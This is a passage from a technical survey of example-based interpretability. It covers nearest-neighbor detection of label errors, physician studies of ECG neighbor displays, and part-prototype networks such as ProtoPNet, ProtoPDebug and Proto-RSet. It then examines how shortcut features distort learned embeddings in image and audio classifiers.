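| ANLI | 47.2 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| HANS | 52.4 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

On one type of HANS pair, where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, the nearest-neighbor vote raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6%. BERT's overall HANS score did not change, so its accuracy on entailments must have fallen. Large gains would be surprising, because the vote uses the same embedding as the network. The four nearest neighbors of the jumping-man example were all contradictions, so a vote among them gives the same wrong answer as the network.

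### Finding wrong labels

The neighbors of misclassified pairs were sometimes mislabeled, which suggested a way to search for label errors. To test it, Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10% of the 1,666 training pairs, or about 167, and trained BERT on them all. For each validation pair, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training pair and flagged that training pair if they differed. BERT learns from the whole training set, so one wrong label should affect its prediction less than it would affect a prediction copied from the nearest pair.

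The method flagged roughly 145 pairs, and about 122 of them were among the 167 with wrong labels, for a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73. The baseline flagged the pairs with the highest training loss, meaning those whose labels the trained model fit worst. It had to flag about 65% of the training data to find as many errors.

That baseline was very weak, since flagging a random 73% of the pairs would reach the same recall. It probably did badly because BERT had memorized many of the wrong labels, which lowered their loss. Other ways of using the network's outputs do better. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) got the best results in most settings by averaging a network's probabilities over its whole training run, which includes the period before it memorizes wrong labels.

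*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) compared neighbor votes with methods that track the network during training. On errors that human labelers had made in CIFAR-10, a neighbor method scored 97.8 and the best tracking method 98.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 87.4 and 92.3. Neighbor votes are therefore good at finding wrong labels, but not clearly the best method. Their practical advantage is that they need no training on the task if a suitable embedding already exists.

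Rajani and colleagues' procedure also needs many validation examples, because it can flag a training pair only if that pair is the nearest neighbor of some validation pair. They had 9,842 validation pairs for 1,666 training pairs. The full SNLI training set has about 550,000 pairs, so the same validation set could flag at most 2% of them. Later methods avoid this limit by comparing every training example with its own neighbors.

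Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, start with such a comparison. Their method, Relabeler, accepts a label if it matches the majority of the example's neighbors. Disagreement is weaker evidence, because correctly labeled examples near a class boundary often have neighbors from the other class. Relabeler therefore trains a classifier on the accepted examples and also accepts any remaining label that the classifier predicts. It repeats this until no more labels pass. For each example still under suspicion, with features x and recorded label ỹ, it chooses the label y that maximizes

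P(y | x) · P(ỹ | x, y)

The first factor is how well y fits the example, and the second is how likely an example of class y is to receive the recorded label.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 labels that were still wrong after correction, when 40% were wrong to begin with.

| Kind of error | Neighbor vote | Relabeler |
|---|---|---|
| Random class | 10.21 | 5.01 |
| Similar class | 25.71 | 9.87 |
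| Depends on the image | 24.75 | 7.48 |

A vote among neighbors handles wrong labels best when the errors are random. Suppose an image has nine neighbors that truly belong to its class, and each has a 40% chance of a wrong label. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, one of those classes gets more votes than the correct one only about 1% of the time. If every wrong label names the same class, that class wins about 27% of the time. Success on randomly planted errors is therefore a poor predictor of success on errors that come from systematically confusing one class with another.

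Automatic correction can also do harm. With 20% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-100, the neighbor vote left 32.57% wrong, and even Relabeler left 20.26%. It is safer to have people review the list of suspicious labels.

Label errors can also be harder to detect when they are concentrated among similar examples. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) tested this on web search snippets in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*. They trained BERT on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong, then compared each training label with those of similar examples from a separate set. Detection accuracy was 85.3% for random errors but only 47.6% when the errors fell within a dense cluster. BERT had probably learned the wrong labels and moved the whole cluster toward the wrong class, since the separate set had no planted errors that could explain the drop. Embeddings from a Llama model that had not trained on these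 labels gave lower accuracy overall, but it fell only from 51.2% to 41.7%, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Showing neighbors to physicians

Suresh and colleagues tested whether neighbors help people decide when to trust a prediction. Their network classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three irregular types (supraventricular, ventricular and fusion). It was 98.3% accurate overall but only about 70% accurate on supraventricular and fusion beats, which made up 2.7% and 0.8% of the data.

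For each beat, the interface showed the 50 nearest training beats as a row of dots, ordered by similarity and colored by label, with a histogram of their labels beside the row. Users could select dots to overlay those neighbors' waveforms, which looked like a single curve if the neighbors were consistent and a tangle if they weren't. In an editor, users could amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the beat and see how its neighbors changed.

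Eleven physicians and three medical students judged 12 beats with each of three displays. The network misclassified four of each 12. The baseline display showed the predicted class, its probability and the parts of the waveform that LIME rated as important. The table shows the average share of predictions that participants agreed with.

| Prediction | Baseline | Neighbors | Neighbors and editor |
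|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With the baseline display, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven participants leaned toward the right answer at first but then found reasons to accept the network's wrong one. When the display showed neighbors, participants agreed with wrong predictions much less often, though they often asked for more information instead of rejecting the prediction. The editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions further, and because participants always used it last, practice may have affected its results. The study was also small, with 56 judgments of wrong predictions per display.

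Participants made good use of split votes. For one beat, most of the neighbors were normal and the rest were supraventricular. One participant noticed that the normal neighbors had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, while the supraventricular neighbors and the beat itself did not. The participant went against the majority and correctly classified the beat as supraventricular.

The editor could also mislead. One participant thought the network had called a beat ventricular because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would make the neighbors more normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the ventricular label. But another participant pointed out that ventricular beats are typically broad. The edit confirmed the first participant's guess about how the network behaved, and they took this as a sign that its reasoning was medically sound.

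Participants also had trouble when the neighbors looked unlike the beat. Suresh and colleagues think this happened partly because some types of beat were rare, which left too few similar examples to fill the list. None of the participants thought of this explanation, though they understood it once the researchers described it after the study. The interface showed how many of the neighbors belonged to each class, but not how many training examples did.

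## Learned image-part prototypes and the removal of shortcuts

A list of neighbors does not show which shared feature made them similar to the input. Part-prototype networks make the comparison more specific by matching patches of the image to learned prototypes, with each match adding to the score of a class. If one of the prototypes is a patch of sand, a person can find it and try to remove it.

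### From patches to a class score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the first of these networks, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognize 200 bird species. Training requires only the species of the bird in each photograph, with no annotation of heads or wings. The network classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, which processes an image region by region, converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector z is the embedding of one patch.
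2. Each part-prototype pⱼ is a vector of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − pⱼ‖² from the prototype to every patch and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero.
3. Of the 49 similarities for a prototype, the network keeps only the largest, gⱼ(x).
4. The score of class k is a weighted sum over the prototypes:

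score(k) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ gⱼ(x)

Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. Each species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 in all. When Chen and colleagues showed the network a red-bellied woodpecker, its head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype.

The cow on sand can serve as a small example. Suppose a network has two prototypes for each animal, and ε is 0.0001.

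| Prototype | Class | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's head | Cow | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Pasture | Cow | 4.00 | 0.22 |
| Camel's hump | Camel | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Sand | Camel | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the score is 3.26 + 0.22 = 3.48 for cow and 0.69 + 4.61 = 5.30 for camel. The network predicts camel with a probability of 86%, and 4.61 of the camel score comes from the sand prototype. Without it, the camel score would be 0.69 and the network would predict cow with a probability of 94%.

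### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training begins by adjusting the embedding and the prototypes together. During this stage the final weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. The loss is

classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The clustering term, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over all training images. Minimizing it gives every image at least one patch close to a prototype of its class. The separation term, Sep, is the same average computed with the prototypes of all the other classes, with a minus sign, so minimizing it keeps patches away from those prototypes.

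The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, projection leaves confident correct predictions unchanged if it moves the prototypes only slightly.

The last stage fits only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes toward zero, so that the network recognizes a species by what it resembles and relies less on what it does not.

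The design loses little accuracy on birds. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original network. Accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher, and three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8%.

### Why a shortcut can become a prototype

The clustering and separation terms reward any patch that appears only in images of one class, whether it shows a distinctive wing or a watermark.

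ProtoPNet can partly guard against background shortcuts by automatically discarding prototypes whose closest training patches come from several classes. Chen and colleagues found that such prototypes usually show background. This rule removes prototypes of sky that appears behind many species. But a background that appears behind only one species makes an effective shortcut, and the rule keeps its prototype because the closest patches all come from that species.

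In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) illustrate a shortcut with the example of a blue square that appears on every training photograph of the crested auklet, a seabird. A network that learns the square as a prototype can miss auklets in photographs without the square and mistake another bird for an auklet when the square is present.

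A heatmap, which highlights the regions of one image that most affected the network's prediction, could also reveal that the network relied on the square. But someone would have to happen to examine an image that contains the square, and the heatmap wouldn't show what the network compared that region with. Prototypes and their final weights are the same for every image, so a person can review all of them before the model makes any errors in use. They can also look up the training patches that best match a suspicious prototype. If the patches show different birds but always the same blue square, the prototype probably detects the square. The prototype's picture alone is weaker evidence, because it doesn't always make clear what the prototype represents.

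The difference also affects how people can correct a model. *IAIA-BL* (2021) applies part-prototypes to mammograms, where the task is to classify the margin of a mass in the breast. An ordinary ProtoPNet could choose a prototype from any region of a training image, even one that contained no part of the lesion. The remedy was to have radiologists mark the relevant region in a small subset of the images and add a penalty when a prototype responded outside it. For an image x with mask m, which is 1 at relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to

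Σ ‖(1 − m) · A(p, x)‖ over prototypes p of the correct class + Σ ‖A(p, x)‖ over all other prototypes

Here A(p, x) is the map of how strongly prototype p responds at each pixel. In *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), the marked region can be the whole lesion or only the part of its margin that determines the class. The trained model scored 0.951 at distinguishing types of margin, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and its prototypes showed medically relevant features. But each mask applies to only one image, so to rule out a shortcut, an annotator may have to mark it in many images.

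### Forbidding a prototype

Deleting a bad prototype is the simplest correction, but Bontempelli and colleagues explain why it often fails. If the rest of the network keeps training, another prototype can learn the same shortcut, because the shortcut still predicts the label in the training data. Refitting only the final weights prevents this, but a network that relied on a strong shortcut may not have learned other good prototypes.

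Their method, ProtoPDebug, asks a person for feedback and then trains the network to avoid what the person rejected. Each round has four steps:

1. For each prototype, show the person the training images that match it best, with the matching region highlighted. Bontempelli and colleagues used five images for birds and ten for X-rays.
2. If the person identifies a shortcut, cut out the region that contains 95% of the prototype's response and add its embedding to a forbidden set F. The person can forbid it for one class or for all of them, since snow, for instance, might be irrelevant to recognizing a wolf but useful for recognizing winter.
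3. If a match looks especially good, the person can add it to a set V of features to keep.
4. Continue training with two extra terms in the loss, then return to step 1. Stop when the person finds no more shortcuts.

With s(p, f) for the similarity between a prototype and a cut-out, and n for the number of classes, the extra terms are

forgetting loss = (1/n) Σ over classes y of the largest s(p, f), for p among the prototypes of y and f in F for y

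remembering loss = −(1/n) Σ over classes y of the smallest s(p, v), for p among the prototypes of y and v in V for y

The forgetting loss acts on whichever prototype of a class is closest to a forbidden cut-out. With the value of ε that Bontempelli and colleagues used, a prototype identical to the cut-out has a similarity of 18.4, and one at a squared distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.69, so training strongly favors moving the prototype away from the cut-out. The penalty stays in place during later rounds, which discourages the network from relearning the shortcut.

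The remembering loss acts on the worst match between a prototype and an approved cut-out, so it pulls every prototype of a class toward every approved cut-out. This could make the prototypes more alike. Bontempelli and colleagues needed this loss for the X-rays but not for the birds.

### From colored squares to chest X-rays

The first test used five bird species. Bontempelli and colleagues added a colored square to the training images of three of them, with a different color for each species, and left the test images unchanged. They measured F1, which combines the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. All the models had nearly perfect F1 on the training images, but on the test images an ordinary ProtoPNet did much worse than one trained without the squares.

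ProtoPDebug closed this gap with one forbidden cut-out per square. IAIA-BL's penalty did not help with masks for only three images, and did not close the gap even with masks for every training image. But the researchers gave ProtoPDebug the squares at the start, so this test does not show that a person would have found them. ProtoPDebug also sometimes learned to rely on water, which nobody had forbidden.

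For a more realistic test, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species whose natural backgrounds misled the network. They pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and selected the 20 species for which training on whole photographs, instead of on birds alone, hurt performance the most. They then corrected the network for the five worst-affected species. The table gives each species' F1 and the share of its prototypes' response that fell on the bird, averaged over its two prototypes.

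| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Response on the bird before | Response on the bird after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

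More than half of the total gain came from the violetear. The response of the flycatcher's prototypes shifted onto the bird about as much as the violetear's, but the flycatcher's F1 barely changed. Moving a prototype from the background to the bird evidently doesn't guarantee that it captures something that distinguishes the species.

The network also learned new shortcuts after the first ones were removed. It had learned tree branches as a prototype for one species, and when the person forbade the branches, it learned a chain instead. The person accepted every prototype only after two rounds of corrections. Stopping after the first round may therefore leave the model with a new shortcut.

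The last test was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training set had 250 positive images and 7,390 negative ones. Many of the negative images came from a collection older than the pandemic, so any feature that identified this collection also helped predict the label. The test images came from two other collections. Over three rounds of corrections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

This was a large improvement, but the final model was still poor. Bontempelli and colleagues report that the original model labeled too many images positive. If their F1 is an average over the two classes, labeling every test image positive would score 0.26, and guessing at random would score about 0.49. The feedback covered only obvious faults, such as prototypes that showed arms or areas outside the body. A radiologist might have given more useful feedback by also indicating which parts of the lungs mattered.

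Projection makes prototypes easier to inspect, but the researchers turned it off in these experiments because it tended to move prototypes toward the shortcuts, making the shortcuts stronger. Without projection, a prototype doesn't have to match any real patch exactly, so the training patches that people see are only its closest matches.

### Searching the equally good final layers

ProtoPDebug must retrain the network after every round, and its penalties do not guarantee that a forbidden feature disappears. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, which avoids retraining by changing only the weights of the final layer. The method describes all the final layers that fit the training data about equally well, called a Rashomon set, then finds one that gives the unwanted prototypes a weight of zero.

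Proto-RSet keeps the embedding and the prototypes fixed and lets each prototype count only toward its own class. For a network with 2,000 prototypes, the final layer is then a list w of 2,000 weights. Let w* be the list with the lowest training loss L*. Near this minimum, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L* + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, individually or together. Donnelly and colleagues usually accept any w whose loss is at most 1.1 times L*. The accepted values of w form an ellipsoid centered on w*. The ellipsoid is long in directions where changing the weights raises the loss only slightly.

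Removing prototype j means setting wⱼ = 0. The lists with wⱼ = 0 form a flat surface, and the method checks whether this surface cuts through the ellipsoid. If it does, the intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, and the person can then remove another prototype. If it does not, the method reports that every acceptable final layer uses the prototype.

For example, suppose a class has two prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and L* is 1, so the loss may rise by at most 0.1. Let H have 1 on its diagonal and r everywhere else, where r measures how interchangeable the prototypes are. If the first weight drops to 0, the best new value for the second is 1 + r, and the loss rises by ½(1 − r²). With r = 0.95, the second weight rises to 1.95 and the loss rises by about 0.05, so the first prototype can be removed. With r = 0, the second prototype cannot compensate, and the loss rises by 0.5, which is over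 the limit, so the method keeps the first prototype. Donnelly and colleagues saw the same kind of compensation in a real network, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

They tested the method on birds, cars and dogs with six base networks for each. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in every case, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly as they removed up to 100 prototypes at random.

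### A study with 31 participants

To test whether laypeople could use Proto-RSet, Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species. They trained several ProtoPNets and chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, which had 1,509 prototypes. They asked participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colored square.

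Fifty-one people completed the task. The researchers excluded 20 for finding at most two of 27 unmistakable square prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes from images without squares. The remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes on average. The researchers then applied the same removals with three other methods. The table gives the average computing time and change in validation accuracy, in percentage points, with standard deviations.

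| Method | Minutes of computation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Refit the final layer with a penalty on the removed prototypes | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet used about 1/45 of ProtoPDebug's computing time, and its effect on accuracy was much more predictable. It also enforced the removals better. For one participant who found all 27 unmistakable prototypes, ProtoPDebug's model still had 21 prototypes that focused on squares, while Proto-RSet's model had 7, all of which the participant had overlooked.

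However, removing the shortcuts did not make the model more accurate on ordinary photographs. The validation images had no squares, so accuracy on them measured how well the model recognized birds without the shortcut. Proto-RSet can give more weight to the network's existing bird prototypes, but it cannot improve them or add features the network never learned. Removing the shortcuts probably helped mainly by stopping colored squares from changing predictions, which accuracy on these images does not measure.

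The results also describe only people who had already shown that they could recognize the squares. About two in five of those who completed the task did not meet the researchers' standard and were excluded.

### When a suspect prototype cannot go

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on a model that classified photographs of skin lesions into seven categories, both benign and malignant. Ten of its 21 prototypes looked suspicious because they focused on something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers were able to remove nine with Proto-RSet, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet identified the tenth as indispensable. When they removed that prototype anyway and then repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

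The warning was useful because it predicted a real loss of accuracy, but it did not show that the prototype was medically valid. Proto-RSet evaluates a final layer by its loss on the training data, and a shortcut that works throughout the dataset lowers that loss just as a real symptom would. The test images came from the same dataset, so the drop to 57.9% doesn't show whether the prototype detects a symptom or a shortcut either. Donnelly and colleagues faced this problem in the colored-squares study, where they raised the acceptable loss from 1.1 to 1.2 times the minimum because training loss is a less reliable guide when the training data contain a shortcut.

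There are several possible reasons why a suspect prototype cannot be removed. It may show something informative that a layperson doesn't recognize, such as a feature of the skin around the lesion. It may be a shortcut that the model depends on because its other prototypes are poor. The embedding may also lack the features needed for better prototypes.

Some possible reasons why a suspect prototype can't be removed are testable. Proto-RSet can add candidate prototypes from random patches of the training images and recompute the ellipsoid. If the suspect prototype can then be removed, the model had only lacked an alternative. If it still can't, the next step is to test the model on images from another clinic, or to alter the suspicious feature and see whether the prediction changes. A large drop in accuracy at the new clinic would suggest a shortcut. Fixing it would require different training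 data or a new embedding, because no choice of final-layer weights would be enough.

### Accuracy and scale

Correcting prototypes is worthwhile only if people use part-prototype models, and so far few do. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on these models, 42 of them on images, and concluded that people are still more likely to choose ordinary networks, partly because they are more accurate. Training a part-prototype model also involves several stages and many settings. Repeated runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, so faults found in one trained model may not appear in the next.

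The gap in accuracy has since narrowed. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing network unchanged and learns a set of prototypes that summarizes its patch embeddings. A new final layer computes class scores from the prototypes, using only non-negative weights. The table compares ProtoQuant's accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with that of the original networks and of InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method.

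| Base network | Original | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 67.80 | 77.86 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.80 | 82.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 79.20 | 80.13 |

On birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy with one base network, compared with 88.4% for the original network. With another, it matched the original at 86.9%. A person can disable one of its prototypes without retraining. But the embedding stays the same, so the remaining prototypes can still use any shortcut in the original network's features.

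Inspection becomes harder as models grow. Janusz and colleagues suggest about ten prototypes per class, or 10,000 for ImageNet. The participants in the colored-square study took 33.6 minutes with 1,509 prototypes, or 1.3 seconds per prototype if they looked at all of them. At that rate, checking 10,000 would take almost four hours, and most real shortcuts are harder to recognize than a colored square.

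### Shortcuts that a person may miss

Both ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet depend on someone recognizing the fault. Some shortcuts in real data are about as easy to see as the planted squares. Elhadri and colleagues show a skin-lesion model with a prototype for colored patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reports that prototypes exposed labeling errors and unwanted text in X-rays, and that people could disable the undesired prototypes directly.

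Other shortcuts might look like legitimate evidence or be visible only to an expert. For example, a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners has no obvious location in an image, and a patch that reflects it could look like ordinary lung tissue. Elhadri and colleagues also note that people struggle to judge prototypes that combine several concepts. Feedback can even reduce accuracy when a model relies on a useful feature that people find unintuitive. In a later version of their paper, Bontempelli and colleagues report an online experiment in which laypeople gave effective feedback, but this result may not extend to shortcuts that only experts can recognize.

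A shortcut can also be spread over many prototypes. Janusz and colleagues found that one version of their bird model was 87.76% accurate with all its prototypes, but 67.21% accurate when each class could use only its ten most heavily weighted ones. Much of the evidence for a class therefore came from prototypes with smaller weights, which a person checking only the top ten would miss. After further training with ten prototypes per class, accuracy recovered to 86.07%, so the evidence can be concentrated in fewer prototypes with little loss of accuracy.

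In the cow example, one sand prototype contributed 4.61 points to the camel score. Twenty prototypes that each contributed 0.23 points because of some sand at the edge of a patch would have nearly the same effect, and none of them would stand out. Removing a prototype also might not help. Two prototypes that respond to the same shortcut are largely interchangeable, so if a person removed one, Proto-RSet could increase the weight of the other. The training loss would hardly change, and the model would rely on the shortcut as much as before. To find out whether a correction worked, people therefore need to test the model on images in which the shortcut is absent or points to the wrong class.

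## When the model's similarity differs from the one that matters

A person can correct a prototype only after recognizing what it responds to, and a list of neighbors is most useful when the person can see why those examples are close to the input. The main objection to models that predict from examples is that people often can't do this, because a deep network computes the similarity. The argument has four steps:

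1. The model shows which examples produced a prediction, together with their labels and weights.
2. It does not show why those examples are close to the input. The distance usually comes from an embedding with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and none of them has a name such as "background".
3. People therefore infer the reason by looking for something that the examples and the input have in common.
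4. This inference is reliable only if the network measures similarity roughly as people do, and ordinary training does not ensure that, because it rewards shortcuts too.

If this is right, a list of neighbors explains the model's final vote but leaves the embedding unexplained. The cow-on-sand example avoided this problem because we knew what both coordinates meant and could tell which axis to shrink. For real models, the strength of the objection depends on how often embeddings group inputs by the wrong feature and whether people can tell when they do.

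### Embeddings that group inputs by shortcut

In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) measured how a shortcut changes an embedding. They divided handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each and assigned each class a color. They then trained small networks on images in which a chosen share of the digits had their class's color, and tested them on randomly colored digits. When color was unrelated to class in training, the embeddings formed groups by digit. When 95% of the training digits had their class's color, the groups mostly followed color, even though the networks learned only from digit labels. At 99.5%, test accuracy was 20.1%, close to the 20% that a network using only color would score, because a random color matches the class one time in five.

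To describe the change, Zhang and his coauthors defined the alignment loss between two groups G and G′ that belong to the same class but differ in the shortcut:

alignment loss(G, G′) = average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ over all pairs with x in G and x′ in G′

The average distance from the cow on sand to the three cows on pasture is (5.10 + 5.00 + 4.00)/3 = 4.70. Shrinking the background axis to a quarter of its length lowers the average to 1.28. The researchers also estimated mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the class or the shortcut from the embedding.

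They compared both measures with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and shortcut the network handles worst. As the link between color and class grew stronger, worst-group accuracy fell and alignment loss rose. The embedding also contained more information about color and less about the digit.

A theorem in the same paper explains part of this pattern. For each class,

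loss of the worst group − average loss ≤ B · C · (largest alignment loss between groups of the class) + a term that shrinks as the groups get larger

B limits how much the final layer can magnify a difference between embeddings, and C limits how fast the loss changes with the class scores. If two embeddings are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most B·d and their losses by at most B·C·d. Averaging this bound over all pairs with one example from each of two groups limits the difference between the groups' average losses. No group's average loss can exceed the class average by more than the largest difference between groups.

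The bound works only one way. Two groups can be far apart and a model can still predict both correctly if its final layer ignores the direction in which they differ. A k-NN vote has no such layer, so a large distance between cows on pasture and cows on sand directly affects which neighbors vote.

Zhang and his coauthors propose to remedy this by changing the embedding. They first train an ordinary network, whose predictions tend to follow the shortcut. They then train a second network to bring together the embeddings of images with the same class but different predictions from the first network, and to push apart those of images with different classes but the same prediction. The table shows the results of varying these rules on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, where 95% of the training images have the background that matches the type of bird. "Prediction" means the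 first network's prediction, and the last two columns give mutual information.

| Brought together | Pushed apart | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Alignment loss | Class | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3 | 96.8 | 0.693 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2 | 95.6 | 0.622 | 0.359 | 0.160 |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1 | 93.6 | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.016 |
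| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5 | 90.9 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.002 |

All four embeddings contained nearly the same amount of information about the class. Worst-group accuracy rose as the information about the background fell, while alignment loss tracked this rise less closely. On a second dataset, photographs of celebrities labeled by hair color, neither measure ranked the two middle versions correctly. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 6 points because the background helps with typical images.

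In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) used a standard algorithm to cluster the embeddings of a network trained to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, without specifying the shortcut. They calculated the clusters' purity, the share of examples that match the most common value in their cluster. With 16 clusters, purity was 97.00% for hair color and 97.80% for gender, which had played no part in training. With four clusters, it was 95.55% for hair color and 96.48% for gender.

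The difference between the two purities is too small to mean much, since nearly all the blond people in the dataset are women and a cluster of blond women is pure for both hair color and gender. The high purity for gender is better evidence that the embedding reflects more than hair color, because otherwise the many women who are not blond would have shared clusters with the men.

The embedding contained enough information about hair color, but the original final layer relied too much on gender. When Le and his coauthors retrained only that layer, using a small set of images balanced between the groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 88.3%. Their own method, which needs no gender labels, reached 89.7%. It removes about half of the network's weights, chosen so that images of the same class from different clusters move closer together.

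An embedding can fail in two ways that need different repairs. It may lack a feature that the task requires, or it may contain the feature while a shortcut dominates the distances. Retraining the final layer on balanced data helps to distinguish the two. If accuracy on the worst group recovers, the feature is present, and reweighting the coordinates might also fix the list of neighbors.

### Familiar and changed backgrounds in sound recordings

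Prototypical networks classify new inputs using a few examples of classes that were absent from training, so they depend heavily on the embedding. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) tested how backgrounds affect such classifiers. They mixed recordings of sounds such as coughs and pigs with unrelated backgrounds such as vacuum cleaners and thunderstorms, with the background 8 decibels below the main sound. After two people checked the mixtures for clarity, 16,378 remained.

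In each test, the classifier received one or five labeled examples per class and then classified new recordings. In the familiar condition, the new recordings had the same kinds of background as the examples of their class. In the changed condition, they had backgrounds that could also occur with other classes.

The researchers computed class averages from the outputs of different layers to find where in the network the problem arises. The table shows the results for a 12-layer network with five examples per class. The last row comes from their main experiment.

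| Source of the embedding | Familiar backgrounds | Changed backgrounds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block of layers | 47.23 | 40.62 | 6.6 |
| Second block | 53.55 | 47.01 | 6.5 |
| Third block | 58.99 | 53.21 | 5.8 |
| Final embedding | 79.34 | 68.89 | 10.5 |

Abu Ayoub and his coauthors conclude that the network encodes the shortcut from the first layer on. But a gap at the first layer is not surprising, because a recording is the sum of its sounds and any embedding close to the raw signal will reflect all of them. The later layers matter more for the objection, because they made the classes much easier to tell apart but did not remove the influence of the background. The gap was largest in the embedding that the classifier normally uses.

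More examples per class widened the gap between accuracy on familiar backgrounds and accuracy on changed ones. Going from one example to five raised a four-layer prototypical network's accuracy from 52.13% to 71.94% on familiar backgrounds but only from 49.83% to 61.17% on changed ones, so the gap grew from 2.3 to 10.8 points. In tests of other methods with up to ten examples, the gap widened and then leveled off.

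A simple model can explain both effects. Suppose the embedding of an example is the sum of three parts:

z = f + b + e

Here f comes from the sound that defines the class, b from the backgrounds that usually accompany it in the examples, and e from details specific to that recording. Averaging n examples leaves f and b unchanged, while the average of e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The class average therefore represents both the sound and its usual backgrounds more accurately. A new recording with a familiar background matches both f and b. If the background changes, the recording matches only f, and its background may resemble another class's b. More examples make little difference once e has nearly averaged out.

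Adding data therefore repairs this kind of error only if the new examples break the link between class and background.

The researchers also tested recordings with the background removed. Accuracy was lower than with familiar backgrounds but higher than with changed ones, which suggests that a matching background helped the classifiers and a mismatched one misled them.

Their explanation is that background mainly changes the length of an embedding. In the prototypical network, adding a background reduced the average length from 83 to 59, while cosine similarity to the class average, which depends only on direction, fell from 0.938 to 0.928. If length were the main problem, a classifier that compares only directions should have a much smaller gap. In the four-layer network, such a classifier lost 5.97 points on changed backgrounds, compared with 12.65 for a similar classifier that also used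 length. But with four large pretrained audio models, the direction-based classifier lost 10.1 points on average, and classifying by class averages lost 9.9. The length measurements also compare recordings with and without a background, whereas the gap concerns one background versus another.

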